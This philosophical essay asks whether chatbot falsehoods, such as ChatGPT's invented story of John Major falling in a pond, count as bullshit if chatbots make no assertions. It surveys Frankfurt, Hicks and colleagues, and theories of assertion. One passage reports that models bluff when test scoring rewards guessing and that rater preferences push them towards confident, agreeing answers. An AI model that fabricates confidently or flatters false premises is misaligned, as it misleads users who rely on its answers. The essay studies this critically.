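# Whether chatbot falsehoods are bullshit if chatbots make no assertions

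## What is at issue when a chatbot says something false?

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini answer questions in fluent prose, and some of what they produce is false. In October 2023 the philosopher Sarah Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time when John Major, British prime minister from 1990 to 1997, fell in a pond. She knew of no such incident. Fisher (2024) recounts the reply in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*. ChatGPT replied that Major fell in during the summer of 1992, at a garden party or something like it, that he climbed out soaked and smiling with photographers present, and that the episode endeared him to the public. A month later, ChatGPT answered the same prompt by saying there was no record of such an incident, but other users still got false accounts from the same or similar prompts.

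Some people call an answer like this a lie. A commenter on *ChatGPT is bullshit*, a June 2024 post on the linguistics blog Language Log, reports that complaints such as "ChatGPT lied to me" appear regularly on Reddit. Researchers mostly say "hallucination". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues use that word in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), though they grant that the error has little in common with human hallucination. Others say "bullshit". Ethan Mollick called ChatGPT a consummate bullshitter in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2022. In 2024, Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater defended the label in a paper also titled *ChatGPT is bullshit*, arguing that it is more accurate and more useful than "hallucination".

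The choice of word matters because lying, hallucinating and bullshitting are different things. A liar thinks she knows the truth and steers her hearer away from it. Someone who hallucinates misperceives. A bullshitter, in these writers' sense, pays no attention to the truth. People can do all three, but whether a chatbot can do any of them depends in part on whether ChatGPT actually claimed that Major fell in a pond. Some philosophers hold that chatbots never claim anything. If they are right, it is far from obvious that a chatbot can bullshit.

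### Where the falsehoods come from

A chatbot is built on a large language model, a program that developers train to predict text. In the first stage, pretraining, they fit the program to the statistics of a huge body of writing until it can assign a probability to each possible next word in any text (strictly, each token, which may be only part of a word). To generate an answer, it selects a probable word, with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats. In Fisher's example, "cat" or "postman" might follow "The dog barks at the". In the second stage, post-training, developers refine the model, often by asking people to rate its answers and adjusting it towards the highly rated ones. Many chatbots in 2026 also search the web, look up documents or pass a calculation to other software, and then generate a reply that draws on the results.

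Prediction produces many true statements, since "The capital of France is Paris" is a much more common string of words than "The capital of France is Berlin". It does worse with facts that follow no pattern. Kalai and his co-authors, who work at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, asked an open-source model three times for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if the date was known. The model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

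They also prove that some errors of this kind are to be expected. Take the task of sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Any language model can serve as a sorter: accept a statement if the model gives it a probability above some threshold, and otherwise reject it. A model that rarely generated errors would therefore make a good sorter, and where no good sorter is possible, the model must err. Roughly,

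error rate in generating ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting,

minus correction terms that are small in the cases of interest. For birthdays the result is concrete. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no mistakes.

Post-training could in principle teach a model to say "I don't know" instead. But most of the tests developers use to compare models give a point for a correct answer and nothing for an admission of ignorance, so a guess can only help the score. Kalai and colleagues liken the models to students who bluff in a written exam. Human ratings can have a similar effect. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, and *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence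 that they prefer answers that agree with them. This preference for agreement may have contributed to the answer about the pond, since Fisher's question assumed the fall had happened.

Next-word prediction explains why chatbots produce falsehoods, but whether those falsehoods are bullshit depends on what bullshit is. Fisher writes that, as far as anyone knows, these models assess the probability of word sequences, not whether the result is true, which is close to saying that they have no concern for truth. Kalai and colleagues are warier, pointing out that human speakers also produce one word at a time, so next-word prediction alone settles little.

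### Frankfurt's account of bullshit

In *On bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt (1988) explains bullshit mainly by contrasting it with lying. To lie, a person must think she knows what is true, and to lie well she must fit her falsehood to the truths around it. In that sense she still responds to the truth. The bullshitter's "eye is not on the facts at all", except where they affect whether he can get away with what he says. He picks his statements, or makes them up, to suit his purpose.

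Frankfurt's best-known example is a Fourth of July orator who holds forth about "our great and blessed country" and its divinely guided Founding Fathers. The orator is not lying, because he is not trying to plant beliefs that he takes to be false. He does not much care what his audience thinks about the Founding Fathers. He cares what they think about him, and he wants them to see a patriot with deep feelings about history and God. (Frankfurt introduces the case as an instance of "humbug", the philosopher Max Black's word, before refining Black's account into his own.)

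Bullshit need not be false. Frankfurt compares it to a counterfeit, which may be a perfect copy but is still defective because of how it was made. This is awkward for the debate about chatbots. If ChatGPT's story about the pond is bullshit because of how the system produces text, then "The capital of France is Paris" is bullshit too whenever the system produces it in the same way. The problem Frankfurt describes is how a statement is produced, though a false answer draws attention to it.

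Talk that ignores the truth is not always bullshit. In a "bull session", Frankfurt's example, friends try out opinions on religion or sex, and everyone understands that nobody is committed to what they say. Similarly, Jonathan Webber observes in a Cardiff University blog post, *Bullshit You Can Believe In* (2018), that someone telling a joke about a horse in a bar neither knows nor cares whether it happened, and doesn't hide this. On Frankfurt's account, the bullshitter, by contrast, pretends to be trying to convey the truth and hides that the truth of his statements is of no central interest to him.

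Frankfurt gives bullshit two marks, unconcern with truth and concealment of that unconcern. He calls the first "of the essence of bullshit" and the second the bullshitter's "only indispensably distinctive characteristic". The two do not always occur together, even in his own examples. After an operation, Fania Pascal told her friend Wittgenstein that she felt like a dog that had been run over, and he replied in disgust that she did not know how such a dog feels. Frankfurt takes Wittgenstein to be accusing her of bullshit, of not even trying to get things right. But she was very likely just trying to speak colourfully, and the story gives little sign that she planned to deceive Wittgenstein about what she was doing. Hicks, Humphries and Slater also separate the two marks when they distinguish "soft" bullshit, which involves no intention to mislead the hearer about the speaker's agenda, from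 "hard" bullshit, which does.

The philosopher Andreas Stokke has boiled Frankfurt's view down to four conditions, which Fisher reports:

1. The bullshitter is indifferent to whether what she says is true or false.
2. She is indifferent to what her audience believes.
3. She means to hide from her audience that she is bullshitting.
4. No act of bullshitting is also a lie.

Philosophers have disputed every one of them. Kotzee (2019), in *Bullshit Assertion*, collects several of the counterexamples, though he ends by defending Frankfurt. An exam candidate who cannot answer the question may write a page of carefully checked truths about a related topic, and he seems to be bullshitting even though he cares a good deal about truth. Someone who tells his hosts at an art gallery that Eskimos have a hundred words for snow, knowing that they do not, seems to lie and bullshit at once.

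The first two conditions are hard to apply to chatbots because the word "indifferent" is ambiguous. It can describe a person who has considered whether a remark is true and does not care, or something that has no attitude at all, such as a stone. The orator may well be indifferent in the first sense, but a chatbot can be indifferent only in the second if it has no mind.

### What it takes to assert something

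All four conditions also assume that somebody is saying something. To assert is to put a claim forward as true. Someone who says "There is beer in the fridge" normally does this, unlike someone who asks "Is there beer in the fridge?" But uttering a declarative sentence is not enough to make an assertion. The logician Gottlob Frege separated the content of a sentence from its assertoric force, which is what makes uttering it an assertion. Anyone who says "If it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street" utters the words "it is raining" without asserting that it is. An actor who says "I'm in the biology department" on stage is not asserting that either. So the grammar of ChatGPT's sentences about John Major does not show that anyone asserted them.

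The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* surveys many theories of what gives an utterance the force of an assertion, and many of them belong to one of three families.

In one family of accounts, to assert something is to express a belief or to intend to inform. Kent Bach and Robert Harnish hold that a speaker asserts something when she expresses both the belief that it is so and the intention that her hearer believe it too. If Ann tells a guest that there is beer in the fridge, she intends him to believe it and to take her words as a reason to think that she believes it herself. She is still asserting it if she knows the fridge is empty, because she still intends him to take her words that way.

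Other theorists define assertion by the responsibility the speaker takes on. C. S. Peirce held that an assertion exposes the speaker to penalties if the claim turns out false. Robert Brandom holds that it commits her to defend the claim against reasonable challenges and entitles her hearers to rely on it. If Bill tells Lisa that the station is closed and she asks how he knows, he owes her an answer or a retraction. If she walks to the next station for nothing, she may fairly blame him. Marsili (2024) argues in *The definition of assertion* that commitment alone is not enough, because the speaker must acquire it by explicitly presenting the claim as true.

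The remaining family defines assertion by a rule. In Timothy Williamson's version, the rule is to assert only what you know. Suppose a friend has bought one ticket in an enormous lottery and nobody has heard the result. Telling her "Your ticket did not win", based only on the odds, seems wrong even though it is almost certainly true. Williamson's explanation is that the speaker does not know it. Rival theorists replace knowledge with truth, justification or belief. On any of these versions, a speaker who breaks the rule has still made an assertion because the rule applies to her, just as a footballer who handles the ball is still playing football.

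These families are only a selection. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2017) lists six main answers, including a grammatical view that identifies assertions by their use of declarative sentences. This seems to be the easiest test for a chatbot to pass, but it isn't enough on its own, because the actor also speaks declarative sentences without asserting them.

### The argument, and the ways out of it

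Put Frankfurt's account next to the idea that chatbots assert nothing, and a short argument suggests itself.

1. Bullshitting is a way of asserting.
2. Chatbots assert nothing.
3. So chatbots do not bullshit.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject a premise. Both premises have some support. In support of the first, Frankfurt writes that bullshitting "involves making assertions", and Kotzee treats bullshit, like lying, as a corruption of assertion. In his scheme, an honest speaker asserts what she believes, a liar asserts the opposite of what she believes, and a bullshitter asserts something she neither believes nor disbelieves. In support of the second, a chatbot may lack the beliefs and intentions that one family of theories requires for assertion, and it is hard to see how anyone could make it answer for its claims as Lisa can make Bill answer for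 his.

Fisher raises much the same objection against Hicks, Humphries and Slater. The wind in the trees may make a sound like "shhh" without telling anyone to be quiet, and stones on a beach may happen to spell "hi" without greeting anyone. She argues that if language models have no intentions, they are not speakers either, and calling them bullshitters would be a category error.

If chatbots assert nothing, then on the usual accounts they do not lie, but they do not honestly inform anyone either. "The capital of France is Paris" would be no more ChatGPT's claim than the story about the pond.

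One response is to deny that bullshitting requires assertion, since people seem to bullshit in other ways. Kotzee imagines a professor who warns a student off a rival department by mentioning that "rumours were flying" about it, without knowing or caring whether the rumours are true. The professor's words are accurate, but what they imply is bullshit. Kotzee also thinks that a person can bullshit by asking a question. This example is weaker because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a rhetorical question often has the force of an assertion.

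Another response is that chatbots do make assertions. Theories that explain assertion in terms of commitment or norms put less weight on the speaker's mental states, so they may leave room for a system whose answers people question, challenge and act on. A more cautious version is that chatbots make only "proto-assertions", a proposed category for output with some but not all features of assertion.

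A critic could also accept the argument and direct the charge of bullshit at the text or at people instead of the chatbot. G. A. Cohen held that some academic writing is bullshit because of its own defects, especially an obscurity that nobody could clear up, regardless of the writer's state of mind. But the tale of Major and the pond is clear, so a critic who calls the text bullshit needs to identify a different defect. Mark Liberman, who wrote the Language Log post, sums up chatbots as "Frankfurtian bullshit by proxy", which suggests a human bullshitter behind the machine. Webber's post complicates both versions. He argues that someone who sincerely repeats a bullshit news story is speaking bullshit without bullshitting. But he defines bullshit as whatever bullshitting produces, and on that definition somebody must have been bullshitting at the source.

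Fisher leaves open the possibility that language models "bullshit" only in a metaphorical sense, and that only speakers with thoughts and intentions can do so literally. According to a related view, fictionalism about chatbots, users treat the output as meaningful speech only within a game of make-believe. Within that game, a chatbot might bullshit as a character in a play might lie.

One can also accept the conclusion that chatbots do not bullshit, and that people who say they do have picked the wrong word. Those people would then need another description of what happened when Fisher asked a factual question and got an answer about a garden party, a pond and a crowd of photographers. They could call it a "hallucination", but nobody in this case misperceived anything.

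## What is the argument that ChatGPT bullshits?

Hicks, Humphries and Slater, three philosophers at the University of Glasgow, published *ChatGPT is bullshit* in June 2024. Others had already used the word. Besides Mollick, Normal Tech's *ChatGPT is a bullshit generator* applied Frankfurt's account to ChatGPT about a week after its release in late 2022, and the biologists Carl Bergstrom and C. Brandon Ogbunu did the same in Undark's *ChatGPT Isn't 'Hallucinating.' It's Bullshitting* (2023). Those were short pieces for a general audience. Hicks and his co-authors wrote out definitions, and an argument that they meant to hold whether or not ChatGPT has a mind. In outline it runs:

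1. To bullshit is to produce an utterance while being indifferent to whether it is true.
2. ChatGPT produces utterances.
3. Whether or not ChatGPT has intentions, it is indifferent to whether its utterances are true.
4. So ChatGPT bullshits.

"ChatGPT is bullshit" supports its definition of bullshit with a reading of Frankfurt and argues at some length that ChatGPT is indifferent to truth. The paper says much less about whether ChatGPT produces utterances at all, which is the point that someone who holds the no-assertion view would dispute.

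### Why not "lie" or "hallucination"?

Part of the case for saying that ChatGPT bullshits is that the alternative terms fit its falsehoods badly. Hicks, Humphries and Slater adopt the traditional definition of lying, on which a liar makes a statement she believes to be false and intends another person to believe it, so a liar must have a belief about the subject. They argue that ChatGPT is not a device for representing the world, and that there is good reason to doubt it has beliefs it intends to share. If they are right, the story about the pond did not contradict any belief ChatGPT had about John Major. But they think that if ChatGPT did have beliefs and its sentences failed to match them, its falsehoods would probably be either lies or bullshit.

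Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, a popular version of the argument, uses Macbeth's dagger to object to the word "hallucination". Macbeth's eyesight normally keeps him in touch with the world, but it fails when he sees the dagger. ChatGPT has no perception that could fail, and it produces false sentences the same way it produces true ones, by predicting the next token. Bergstrom and Ogbunu had made a similar point in Undark. They wrote that if ChatGPT claims that 2.5 billion people live on Mars, it has not malfunctioned, because its designers built it to make up plausible replies.

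The journalist Benj Edwards proposed "confabulation" instead, which in psychology means filling a gap in memory without intending to deceive. Hicks, Humphries and Slater reject this term too, because it suggests that the model fills gaps only when it gets something wrong and otherwise tries to pass on what it remembers.

They also think that the word "hallucination" does practical harm. The word encourages people to treat chatbots as human, and it lets the companies and users behind a false statement blame the machine. It also leads engineers to the wrong fix, because it suggests that the chatbot is misperceiving the world and needs better contact with real things.

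The best of these arguments is that true and false answers come from the same process. It doesn't depend on whether ChatGPT can speak. It does imply that ChatGPT bullshits even when it gets things right, which its proponents accept. The complaint about treating chatbots as human is weaker, because bullshitting is a human activity too. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, reject "hallucination", "confabulation" and "bullshitting" as metaphors taken from the human mind. Even if "hallucination" and "confabulation" fit badly, it doesn't follow that "bullshitting" fits.

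### Three definitions

Hicks, Humphries and Slater define bullshit in general and then divide it in two:

- Bullshit in general is "any utterance produced where a speaker has indifference towards the truth of the utterance".
- It is hard bullshit if the speaker produces it "with the intention to mislead the audience about the utterer's agenda".
- It is soft bullshit if the speaker produces it "without the intention to mislead the hearer regarding the utterer's agenda".

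Every piece of bullshit is therefore either hard or soft, but not both. The general term is useful when a listener can tell that a speaker doesn't care about the truth but can't tell whether the speaker is trying to hide this indifference.

Frankfurt did not draw this distinction himself, and the textual case for it is that he describes bullshit in two different ways. Mostly he describes bullshitters by what they lack. They have "no conviction" about what the truth is, and they may not even intend to deceive anyone about the facts. In a 2002 reply to Cohen, he called the defining feature of bullshit "a lack of concern with truth, or an indifference to how things really are". His one positive condition, in a passage that Language Log quotes, is that the bullshitter *necessarily* tries to deceive us about his "enterprise", meaning what he is up to in speaking.

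Hicks, Humphries and Slater find the positive condition surprising because some of Frankfurt's own examples seem to fail it. One is Fania Pascal's remark that she felt like a run-over dog. They write that it "stretches credulity" to suppose she meant to deceive Wittgenstein about how much she knew of such a dog's feelings.

As Frankfurt reads it, Wittgenstein's complaint was that Pascal wasn't trying to be accurate, which has nothing to do with concealment. The example therefore works even if she wasn't bullshitting in any sense. Practical Ethics' *The Weaponization of Bullshit* (2022) defends her, arguing that she was using a perfectly comprehensible figure of speech and that Wittgenstein was the one "full of it".

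The other example is advertising, which Frankfurt counts among the "most indisputable and classic paradigms" of bullshit. He discusses Marlboro advertisements with the message that smokers are as brave as cowboys. But people expect advertisers to say misleading things, and it is hard to imagine that Marlboro's advertisers pretended to believe this message. They didn't need anyone to believe it either, as long as smokers associated the brand with cowboys.

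This example is less convincing than Pascal's. An advertiser who doesn't pretend to believe the slogan may still disguise what he is doing, for instance by presenting a sales pitch as friendly advice. Humphries, one of the paper's authors, seems to classify the case differently. In *Distinction Between Soft Bullshit and Hard Bullshit*, a recorded explanation of the paper, he mentions advertisers alongside politicians when he illustrates the deceptive kind of bullshit.

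The last reason for recognising soft bullshit is the harm it can do. Frankfurt warned that indifference to truth is "extremely dangerous" because civilised life depends on respect for the difference between true and false. Hicks, Humphries and Slater compare a bullshitter who poses as a truth-teller with someone who talks for the sake of talking, without considering whether what he says is true. Both seem to pose the danger that worried Frankfurt.

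Dropping the requirement of concealment, though, makes the definition of bullshit broad enough to include some jokes. To show that a very broad definition of lying would turn jokes into lies, the paper includes one about a man who enters ten puns in a competition, sure that one of them will win, but "no pun in ten did". Someone who tells this joke openly doesn't care whether the competition ever happened, so by the paper's definitions he is producing soft bullshit. So are friends in a bull session, whose talk Frankfurt did not count as bullshit. A footnote mentions his view of bull sessions but does not explain how the definition of soft bullshit would exclude them.

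An obvious fix is to count an utterance as bullshit only if the speaker puts it forward as true. This would exclude the joke, but it would also make assertion a requirement for bullshit, so the output of a chatbot that asserts nothing would be excluded too.

### The argument by cases

Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that ChatGPT is "at minimum" a soft bullshitter, whether or not it has intentions.

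According to this argument, if ChatGPT has no intentions, then it trivially doesn't intend to convey truths, so it is indifferent to whether its utterances are true.

If ChatGPT does have intentions, they presumably match what its designers built it to do, which is to produce text that readers cannot tell from human writing. Accuracy would then matter only as far as it helps to convince readers, so ChatGPT would be indifferent to truth in this case too.

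They anticipate the objection that a program looking for likely continuations has some tendency towards truth. People are right more often than chance, so in text written by people a true sentence will tend to be a likelier continuation than a false one. They accept this, but answer that human bullshitters have the same tendency, because some truth makes bullshit more convincing. A speaker can therefore be fairly accurate without caring about accuracy.

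The argument is simpler if ChatGPT has no intentions. It then treats the mere absence of any attitude to truth as indifference, which critics dispute. If ChatGPT does have intentions, the argument needs more support than it gets. Showing that ChatGPT doesn't intend to convey truths isn't enough, because a liar doesn't intend to convey truths either. The argument must also show that ChatGPT doesn't intend to convey falsehoods, and it relies on the claim about ChatGPT's design to show both.

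There is also a small slip in the conclusion. Calling ChatGPT a soft bullshitter "at minimum" makes it sound as though hard bullshit is soft bullshit with something added. By the paper's definitions they exclude each other. If ChatGPT has intentions, and one of them is to mislead people about what it is doing, then its bullshit is hard and not soft. So if the argument works, it shows that ChatGPT bullshits in the general sense and leaves open which variety it produces. (They go on to argue, more tentatively, that it may produce the hard variety, and that it is in any event a "bullshit machine".)

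### A description of the chatbots of 2023

The version of the argument that involves intentions depends on what ChatGPT's makers designed it to do, so the paper needs to describe the technology correctly. Its central description is still accurate: ChatGPT produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. A setting called "temperature" controls how far the model can stray from the most likely word. A higher temperature makes the text seem more creative and human, but also makes falsehoods more likely.

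The paper leaves out the stage at which people rate the model's answers and developers adjust the model accordingly, even though the first version of ChatGPT had already gone through it. The authors mention this stage in Scientific American, writing that human trainers judge whether the outputs "constitute sensible speech". Sensible speech need not be true, but people who rate answers often want correct ones, and the tests that Kalai and colleagues examined give points for correct answers, even if they also reward lucky guesses. "Convincing rather than accurate" is therefore too simple a summary of developers' aims.

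Other parts of the description are specific to 2023 and early 2024. Hicks, Humphries and Slater consider two ways of using a database to fix the problem. One is to train the model on the database, which makes text resembling its contents more probable but does not ensure that the model reproduces them correctly. The other is to let the chatbot turn a user's question into a database query and write a reply using the result. They think this fails too, because the model writes the query by the same process of word prediction and may request the wrong information or garble the answer. Their evidence includes 2023 tests of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, with the mathematical program Wolfram Alpha. The combination did moderately better on simple problems, but GPT-4 often struggled to put a problem in a form that Wolfram Alpha could use.

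Chatbots now routinely consult outside sources. Training models to reason step by step, which the paper mentions as one of OpenAI's plans, has also become common. According to *New sources of inaccuracy*, a paper on how to study AI hallucinations, OpenAI was claiming by August 2025 that GPT-5 had made "significant advances" in reducing them. Even if OpenAI is right about its own product, a lower error rate does not show that ChatGPT has stopped bullshitting, because true statements can also be bullshit.

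Chatbots might stop bullshitting if they arrived at their answers differently. Fisher argues that it would be enough for a system to check its answers before releasing them, or to replace them with information from elsewhere. On her view, the answers don't have to be true and the sources don't have to be good, just as a person who honestly repeats a mistake from a bad newspaper is not a bullshitter. Hicks, Humphries and Slater would disagree. They say that a chatbot with a database uses it only "to make their responses more convincing". This was easier to believe when chatbots regularly bungled their queries. If a system looks up John Major, finds no record of a pond and reports that there is none, the search has changed its answer in roughly the way that a concern for truth would.

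There was some evidence from the start against the idea that language models have no way to tell true from false. The Normal Tech article that called ChatGPT "the greatest bullshitter ever" also noted that when researchers asked a language model to judge the accuracy of its own answers, it did far better than chance. This doesn't show that the model cares about the difference, since every competent liar can also tell true from false.

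### Rocks, books and make-believe

Hicks, Humphries and Slater themselves raise the problem that if a thing can be indifferent to truth just by having no attitudes, then many things are. A rock can't care about anything, but it would be "patently absurd" to call rocks bullshitters. Books can contain bullshit, but they are not bullshitters either.

They reply that ChatGPT is different. It produces text itself, and it "looks like it performs speech acts independently of its users and designers". (A speech act is something a person does by speaking, such as asserting, asking or promising.) Its sentences normally have meanings. Its design also makes it an effective aid to bullshitting, which they say is not true of pens or dictionaries. They conclude that, even without intentions, ChatGPT produces utterances that "look as if they're truth-apt", meaning capable of being true or false.

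Much of this reply is about appearances, and a supporter of the no-assertion view can agree that ChatGPT *looks* as if it performs speech acts. Someone who wandered into a theatre without knowing a play was on might likewise mistake an actor's lines for assertions.

ChatGPT differs from a rock and from a book in more than appearance, because its sentences have meanings and nobody wrote them in advance. But these differences don't seem to be enough to make what it does bullshitting. Imagine a short program that keeps printing sentences like "Anna Keller won the Nobel Prize in 1974", picking the name and year at random. Its sentences are meaningful and nearly all false, and nobody wrote them. Most people would hesitate to say that the program was bullshitting, though they might well say it of anyone who published the results as fact. Fisher points out a more promising difference, which is that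 ChatGPT's sentences come as answers to people's questions and have the same role in a conversation as a person's answers would.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater come closer to the real difficulty in a footnote to the passage on rocks. Rocks cannot express propositions, the things that are true or false, but perhaps ChatGPT can't either. It might be only a means by which people express them, or, if it has no intention to communicate, its output might be meaningless. They reply that even if chatbots don't express propositions, "we can still meaningfully talk about them as expressing propositions". They have in mind fictionalism about chatbots, which they credit to a 2023 paper by the philosopher Fintan Mallory.

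This is a bigger concession than its place in a footnote suggests. If ChatGPT's story about the pond expresses a proposition only within a game of make-believe, then the story is true or false only within that game, and ChatGPT can be indifferent to its truth only there. So the paper should conclude only that ChatGPT bullshits within the game, but it states its conclusion without that restriction. The authors are more careful in Scientific American, where they admit that it "might be a bit of a pretense" to regard ChatGPT as having a conversation with us, and say that "bullshit" seems to fit if we do regard it that way.

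Nor would expressing a proposition be enough for an assertion, since a sentence can have content without assertoric force.

### Who is the speaker?

The general definition refers to an "utterance" and to a "speaker" who is indifferent to its truth. Applying either word to ChatGPT needs a defence. The argument by cases concerns indifference, so even if it succeeds, it doesn't show that ChatGPT is a speaker. Hicks, Humphries and Slater write at one point of language models' "assertions" turning out to be false, and they list "assertion" as a keyword, but they give no theory of assertion on which a chatbot could make one.

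They also use a second, looser definition. The paper's introduction defines bullshit as "speech or text produced without concern for its truth", which doesn't mention a speaker. Humphries uses both definitions in consecutive sentences of his recording, describing bullshit first as "anything that's produced without regard for the truth" and then as any sentence "where the speaker doesn't care about what the truth is". The program that prints Nobel Prize winners at random produces text without concern for its truth, so its output is bullshit on the looser definition, but on the stricter one it is bullshit only if the program is a speaker.

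Fisher doubts that a thing without intentions can be a speaker, but she considers one way to defend the argument anyway. In some uses of the word "say", what someone says depends more on the conventions of the language than on what the speaker intended. In that sense, ChatGPT's sentence about the pond says something that any reader of English can work out. But she thinks this isn't enough to save the argument, because bullshitting is an activity, and a sentence's conventional meaning doesn't show that anyone is engaged in it.

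Her objection is a particular problem for the argument by cases. If ChatGPT has no intentions, it follows that it is indifferent to truth, but on many views of language it also follows that it is not a speaker. If it has intentions, it has a better claim to be a speaker, but its indifference no longer follows automatically. The evidence for indifference would then have to come from how developers build and train these systems, and that evidence has been changing since 2023. To keep inferring indifference from a lack of intentions, Hicks, Humphries and Slater would have to explain how something without intentions could still be a speaker.

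## Why might a chatbot make no assertions?

Philosophers who deny that chatbots assert anything give different reasons, and the reason determines what else a chatbot cannot do. If ChatGPT's sentences have no meaning, then it neither asserted that John Major fell in a pond nor answered Fisher's question, and what it printed was neither true nor false. If its sentences have meaning but nobody can hold it accountable for them, then it printed a false sentence without asserting it. An argument that chatbots cannot bullshit may therefore succeed given one of these reasons and fail given the other.

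### No intentions, and so no meaning

Mallory (2023) gives the most sweeping reason in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*. He starts from the conflict that people learn things from chatbots, yet nearly every major theory of how words get their meanings implies that chatbot output has no meaning. He describes three kinds of theory that imply this.

On externalist theories, a name refers to someone because the people who use it have the right causal or social relation to that person. People who say "John Major" picked up the name from others, in a chain that leads back to the man. On one version, each speaker in the chain must intend to repeat the name as others used it. A chatbot's training text is full of people's uses of the name, but the chatbot never intended to repeat them.

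Intention-based theories, which owe much to the philosopher Paul Grice, explain an utterance's meaning by what the speaker is trying to get across. A system with no intentions isn't trying to get anything across.

Conventionalists hold that speech has meaning because speakers follow conventions, and that speakers follow a convention only if they could do otherwise. Driving on the left is a convention, unlike the beating of a heart. If a chatbot can only do what its program makes it do, it follows no conventions.

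None of these arguments is conclusive. Mallory himself remarks that externalists seldom explain why a program trained on human writing would be cut off from the causal chains behind that writing. In a footnote he quotes the philosopher Herman Cappelen, who imagines using text found on the ground to ask for a quarter, then learning that spilled ink made the marks by accident. Cappelen thinks it preposterous to deny that the marks were English. Mallory also draws on Bernard Williams, who held that asserting involves deciding whether to say what one believes, and that machines cannot do this. This argument proves less than Mallory needs, because the sentences machines produce could still mean something even if machines don't assert them.

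Mallory accepts that chatbot output is literally meaningless, but he denies that its users must therefore be confused. He thinks they are playing a game of make-believe, as the philosopher Kendall Walton described it in his account of fiction. In such a game, props determine what the players are to imagine. If an actor stabs Caesar with a banana, the audience will imagine a dagger, regardless of why the banana was grown. Walton also considers cracks in a rock that happen to spell out the opening of a story about three bears. People could read and enjoy them as a story even though nobody wrote them.

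Players usually care about the imagined world more than the prop, but in *prop-oriented* make-believe they pretend in order to learn or say something about the prop itself, which is a real object. Someone who says that the town of Crotone is in the arch of the Italian boot invites her hearer to imagine Italy as a boot, but her purpose is to tell him where Crotone is. Mallory thinks people use pocket calculators in the same way. A calculator knows nothing about numerals and doesn't intend to communicate. A user who treats the marks on its screen as an answer to "1 + 1" still learns the sum, because the marks reliably match the results of correct arithmetic.

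Chatbots are more elaborate props. When a user asks Siri for the capital of Burkina Faso and gets "Ouagadougou", she imagines a character who has heard her question and answered it. If the software is reliable on capital cities, she can come away knowing the capital. Mallory calls this quasi-testimony because it resembles learning from being told, although outside the game of make-believe nobody has told her anything. He adds that how far to trust a particular chatbot depends on its design and training data. Magnus (2025) makes the same point more bluntly in *On trusting chatbots*, arguing that people could also make believe that a chatbot is sincere and knowledgeable, but that being able to do so gives them no reason to.

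If chatbot output is meaningless and people treat it as meaningful, then either they are pretending or a great many of them are deluded. Mallory's main evidence for pretence is that delusion seems a worse explanation. He reinterprets a famous story about ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist by repeating what patients typed and asking simple questions. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, was startled when his secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room while she used it. Weizenbaum took this for delusional thinking. Mallory replies that if she had really believed someone was in the machine, she might have worried about switching it off at night. He thinks she was more likely absorbed in a pretence, like a theatregoer who cries at a character's death, and wanted privacy.

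This is a plausible account of the secretary, but "deluded or pretending" leaves out people who use ChatGPT every day without having considered whether it means what it prints. Mallory does allow that some people are mistaken, such as those who argue with a bot on Twitter. The Reddit users who complain that ChatGPT lied to them don't sound as if they are pretending either.

Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, object that fictionalism puts ChatGPT on the same level as a pocket calculator. Mallory more or less agrees that it does. He compares better chatbots to better computer-game characters, which are more convincing than Pac-Man but no more real. Williams and Bayne think ChatGPT really is closer to being a speaker than a calculator is, and doesn't just seem closer.

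If Mallory is right, chatbots don't literally make assertions, ask questions, make promises or give warnings, and their sentences are not literally true or false. Even "Siri says that the film is on at 8pm" is literally false, though a hearer can set the pretence aside and learn when the film starts. Within the pretence, a chatbot may do all these things, and perhaps bullshit as well. Mallory intends his account only for existing chatbots, and he allows that future systems might have intentions and speak literally.

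Someone can agree that chatbots have no intentions and still hold that their sentences have meaning. Williams and Bayne point out that a person can say "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" to test a microphone. She understands the sentence and it is true, but she isn't asserting it, because she doesn't intend to inform anyone. Fisher's objection that chatbots are not speakers is similar. On this milder view, the sentence about the pond is false, but ChatGPT did not assert it or perform any other speech act that requires an intention. Magnus seems to hold something like this view. He writes that no author has asserted what a chatbot prints, but he also calls the output bullshit.

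### Speech without cooperation

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, thinks it is too easy to escape arguments that chatbots make no assertions because they lack beliefs and intentions. A defender of chatbots can grant that their output isn't strictly assertion, call it "quasi-assertion", and maintain that it passes on knowledge in the same way. Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller ask why an airport loudspeaker announcement should count as an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer does, since passengers learn the same thing either way.

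Almotahari's answer relies on Grice's idea that conversation is a joint activity. People who converse rationally try to contribute what the shared purpose requires, which usually means being informative, truthful, relevant and clear. His argument has six steps:

1. A cooperative speaker must have "discursive respect" for her hearer.
2. Today's language models cannot have discursive respect.
3. So they cannot speak cooperatively.
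4. Asserting requires an ability to pass on knowledge as the best assertions do.
5. Nobody has that ability who cannot speak cooperatively.
6. So today's language models cannot assert.

Discursive respect is a disposition to give the hearer's goal in the conversation its proper weight when deciding what to say, and to act accordingly. Almotahari adapts the idea from the moral philosopher Stephen Darwall, who observes that a boxer can respect his opponent's left hook. The boxer does this by taking the hook into account, whether or not he admires it.

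The argument depends on the second step, which Almotahari supports indirectly. Suppose a woman at a station asks a man she doesn't know whether he needs help, and when he starts to explain, she says she was only curious and walks off. She has wronged him, because people in a joint undertaking owe each other the respect they receive. If chatbots had discursive respect for their users, then users would owe them some in return. But a user who closes the browser tab halfway through ChatGPT's answer owes it no apology, so ChatGPT has no discursive respect for her. Almotahari suggests that this is because disrespect can harm people by making them feel small, but can't harm present-day chatbots in that way.

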